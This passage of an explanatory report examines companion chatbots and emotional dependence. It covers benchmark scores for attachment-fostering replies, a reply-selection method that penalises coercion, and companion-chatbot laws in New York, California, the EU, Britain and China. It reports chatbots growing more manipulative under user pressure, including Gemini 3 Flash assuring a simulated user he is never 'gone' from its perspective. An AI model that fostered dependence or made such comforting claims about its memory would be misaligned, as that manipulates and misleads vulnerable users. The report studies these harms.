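| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82 | An older fast version of Grok: 0.99 |

These averages are all safer than neutral, partly because they include the ordinary conversations. Scores rose significantly under all three kinds of pressure in every model except the two from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok models scored above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange. In one such conversation, Gemini 3 Flash told Ray that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective" and had become a permanent part of its understanding, so a chatbot can apparently promise to remember someone whether or not it has any memory.

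The ranking is more reliable than the scores. The second judge, GPT-5.2, put the models in almost the same order, which makes it less likely that the ranking came from Claude Sonnet 4 favouring its own company's models. But GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, so its highest average was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Of 24 comparisons between one kind of pressure and an ordinary conversation, 22 showed a significant rise in Claude Sonnet 4's scores and only 12 in GPT-5.2's. In seven of the 24, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

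Models from the same company scored much alike, whatever their size. Singh and colleagues conclude that training choices probably matter more than scale, and that companies could therefore reduce this behaviour. They tested only two models per company, though, and newer models have since replaced some of those. Still, all the differences appeared within single conversations, so a company could improve a great deal without changing its chatbot's memory. The test can't measure how much that would help real users, because simulated users can't become attached.

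#### Choosing the least harmful reply

*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* offers one way to do it. The system writes five possible replies and chooses the one with the highest value of

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

where small models trained for the purpose estimate each quantity. On 200 artificial test cases, choosing replies this way raised the average of U from 0.16 to 0.41 compared with the same language model after ordinary fine-tuning.

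Most of the 0.25-point improvement came from lower coercion scores, which fell on average from 2.053 to 1.891 and contributed about 0.20 points after weighting. The average dependency score fell only from 2.327 to 2.301, contributing about 0.03. The method seems to make a chatbot less pushy without making it much less likely to encourage dependence. In a small check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14, close to the 12 expected by chance.

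### Whether a companion has to remember

Twelve American states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. New York and California both regulate companion chatbots, but memory has a different role in each state's definition.

New York's general companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025 and appears in the state's code under the title *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models*. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. The definition, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* reproduces, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship by doing three things:

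- retaining information from earlier interactions or sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asking emotional questions that nobody prompted
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

The definition joins its three criteria with "and", so a system must retain information to meet it. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

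California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar aims but no explicit memory test. LegiScan's *CA SB243* reproduces the text, which defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet people's social needs, "including by" seeming human and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee gives the same definition. The phrase "including by" leaves unclear whether sustaining a relationship is a requirement or just one example of how a chatbot meets social needs.

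Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* treats sustaining a relationship as part of the definition. It describes California's definition as slightly broader than New York's because California's mentions neither retained history nor unprompted questions.

#### Two chatbots under two definitions

Suppose Dennis lives in New York and uses two chatbots. One is a general assistant with memory, which plans his walks and asks how he feels about his operation. The other is a companion app called Rosie, which has the same name, voice and sense of humour every night. The app ends each conversation at midnight and stores nothing from it.

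The assistant meets New York's memory test. Its question about the operation may count as an unprompted emotional question, and it talks to Dennis about personal matters. But the state would also have to show that the company designed the assistant to simulate a relationship, and the company could reply that it mainly sells an efficiency tool. The result could depend as much on how the company advertises the assistant as on what the software does.

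Rosie is designed to simulate a relationship, and it asks about Dennis's feelings and talks about his life. But it retains nothing from earlier sessions, so it probably falls outside New York's general law. A lawyer for the state might argue that "prior interactions" includes messages from earlier the same evening, since the section doesn't define the term, but that reading would be strained because the test is mostly about lasting records.

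In California, the assistant is more likely to count as a companion chatbot. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and people use a general assistant for many other things. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that whether a chatbot outside the exemptions is a companion depends on what it can do, not on its purpose. Rosie probably counts too, because a stable character may sustain a relationship even if only Dennis remembers it. Its maker could argue that a chatbot can't sustain a relationship if it starts every night with no memory of him.

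| | New York's general law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Uncertain, and partly a matter of how the company designs and markets it | Probably a companion |
| Stateless companion app | Probably not a companion | Probably a companion, though its maker could dispute it |

Under New York's definition, a company could therefore escape the duty to have a procedure for suicidal users by removing its chatbot's memory, while leaving the chatbot as warm as before. In the Oxford trial, warmth had clearer effects on attachment than memory did. Stateless companions also can't detect that someone is getting worse from week to week, so the procedure is at least as necessary for these chatbots.

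### New York's twelve-hour rule for minors

A second New York law closes much of this gap for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This definition covers both Rosie and the general assistant. A tool for research or efficiency is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics.

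The law lists 12 unsafe features, including claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. The one on memory bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or "matters personal to the user" that the minor supplied "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session".

This is the closest any of these laws comes to a stateless design. The twelve-hour limit also covers users who never close a thread, because the chatbot must stop using personal matters from the previous day even if the conversation is still open. It still lets the chatbot remember impersonal details, such as a preference for short answers.

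But the rule restricts the use of information, not its storage. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health", but the clause itself does not require companies to delete anything. A court can, though, order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully. The clause also covers only information "acquired from the user", which would exclude a profile that a company bought from a data broker.

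The rule will also affect some adults. Before offering someone the restricted features, a company must check their age by an approved method and have no reason to think they are a minor. Asking adults to state their age won't be enough. A 58-year-old New Yorker who refuses an age check should therefore get a chatbot that can't use what he told it last week about his knee.

#### What the rule could cost

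Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to nuts and asks on Wednesday for a biscuit recipe. The allergy is health information from an earlier session, so the chatbot may not use it unless she mentions it again. The clause has no exception for information that protects the user.

The same problem arises with self-harm. OpenAI's safety summaries carry notes about earlier warning signs into later conversations, and the clause, read literally, would bar ChatGPT from using them with a minor in New York. A monitor that alerted a parent without passing any information to the chatbot might be lawful, depending on whether it counts as a feature of the companion. The attorney general can make regulations that might settle this.

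Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying that the law's broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The uncertainty could be expensive, since the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Companies may respond by switching off all memory for minors or refusing to serve them.

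A California law signed on 10 September 2026 and named after Adam Raine will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company will have to alert the child's parents. LaCasse adds that the law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires independent audits. The time limit directly reduces one opportunity for attachment, whether or not the chatbot remembers the child, while New York's rule restricts what the chatbot can say about earlier conversations.

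### Manipulation and profiles in European law

The European Union has no rule specifically about chatbot memory, but two of its laws limit what companies can do with it. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

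Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect. A company therefore can't defend itself simply by saying it never meant the harm, which partly avoids the problem with definitions of manipulation that require intent. A chatbot that used a record of someone's rent arrears to push a ruinous loan could well break the second ban. A chatbot that told a departing user "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" almost certainly wouldn't, because an extra minute or two of conversation is not significant harm. The bans therefore cover the worst uses of a profile but not most everyday pressure.

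The GDPR applies much earlier, when a company collects and stores the information. People can get a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. These rights can cover what a company has inferred about someone as well as what the person typed. If someone objects to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, the company has to stop. A company also needs a further legal justification, such as explicit consent, to process health data and other specially protected categories.

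The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. In principle, these rules support expiry dates for memories and limits on which memories a system may use for which task. How they apply is open to dispute, because a company that sells a lifelong companion can claim that it needs a lifelong record.

Dennis lives in Britain, where data protection law gives him similar rights but the AI Act doesn't apply. He could demand his record and have a mistaken entry about retirement corrected. But he would first have to suspect that the entry existed, and the right of access wouldn't make him less attached. Companies' own controls have the same weakness, because they work best for people who are already wary of what a chatbot stores about them.

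### China's draft rules on humanlike services

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures that address dependence more directly. They cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft, which is not binding, would prohibit providers from designing these services to replace people's social lives, control them psychologically or encourage addiction.

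The draft would require providers to look for signs of dependence and intervene, remind people that they are talking to AI, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also let users delete their chat history and restrict training on their conversations without separate consent.

The draft would limit memory mainly through deletion and consent, so a companion chatbot could still remember an adult for years if that person consented. Its duty to detect dependence would also give companies a reason to keep some record of past sessions. A program that forgot each session could not detect reliance that grew over months, although it could still measure two hours of continuous use.
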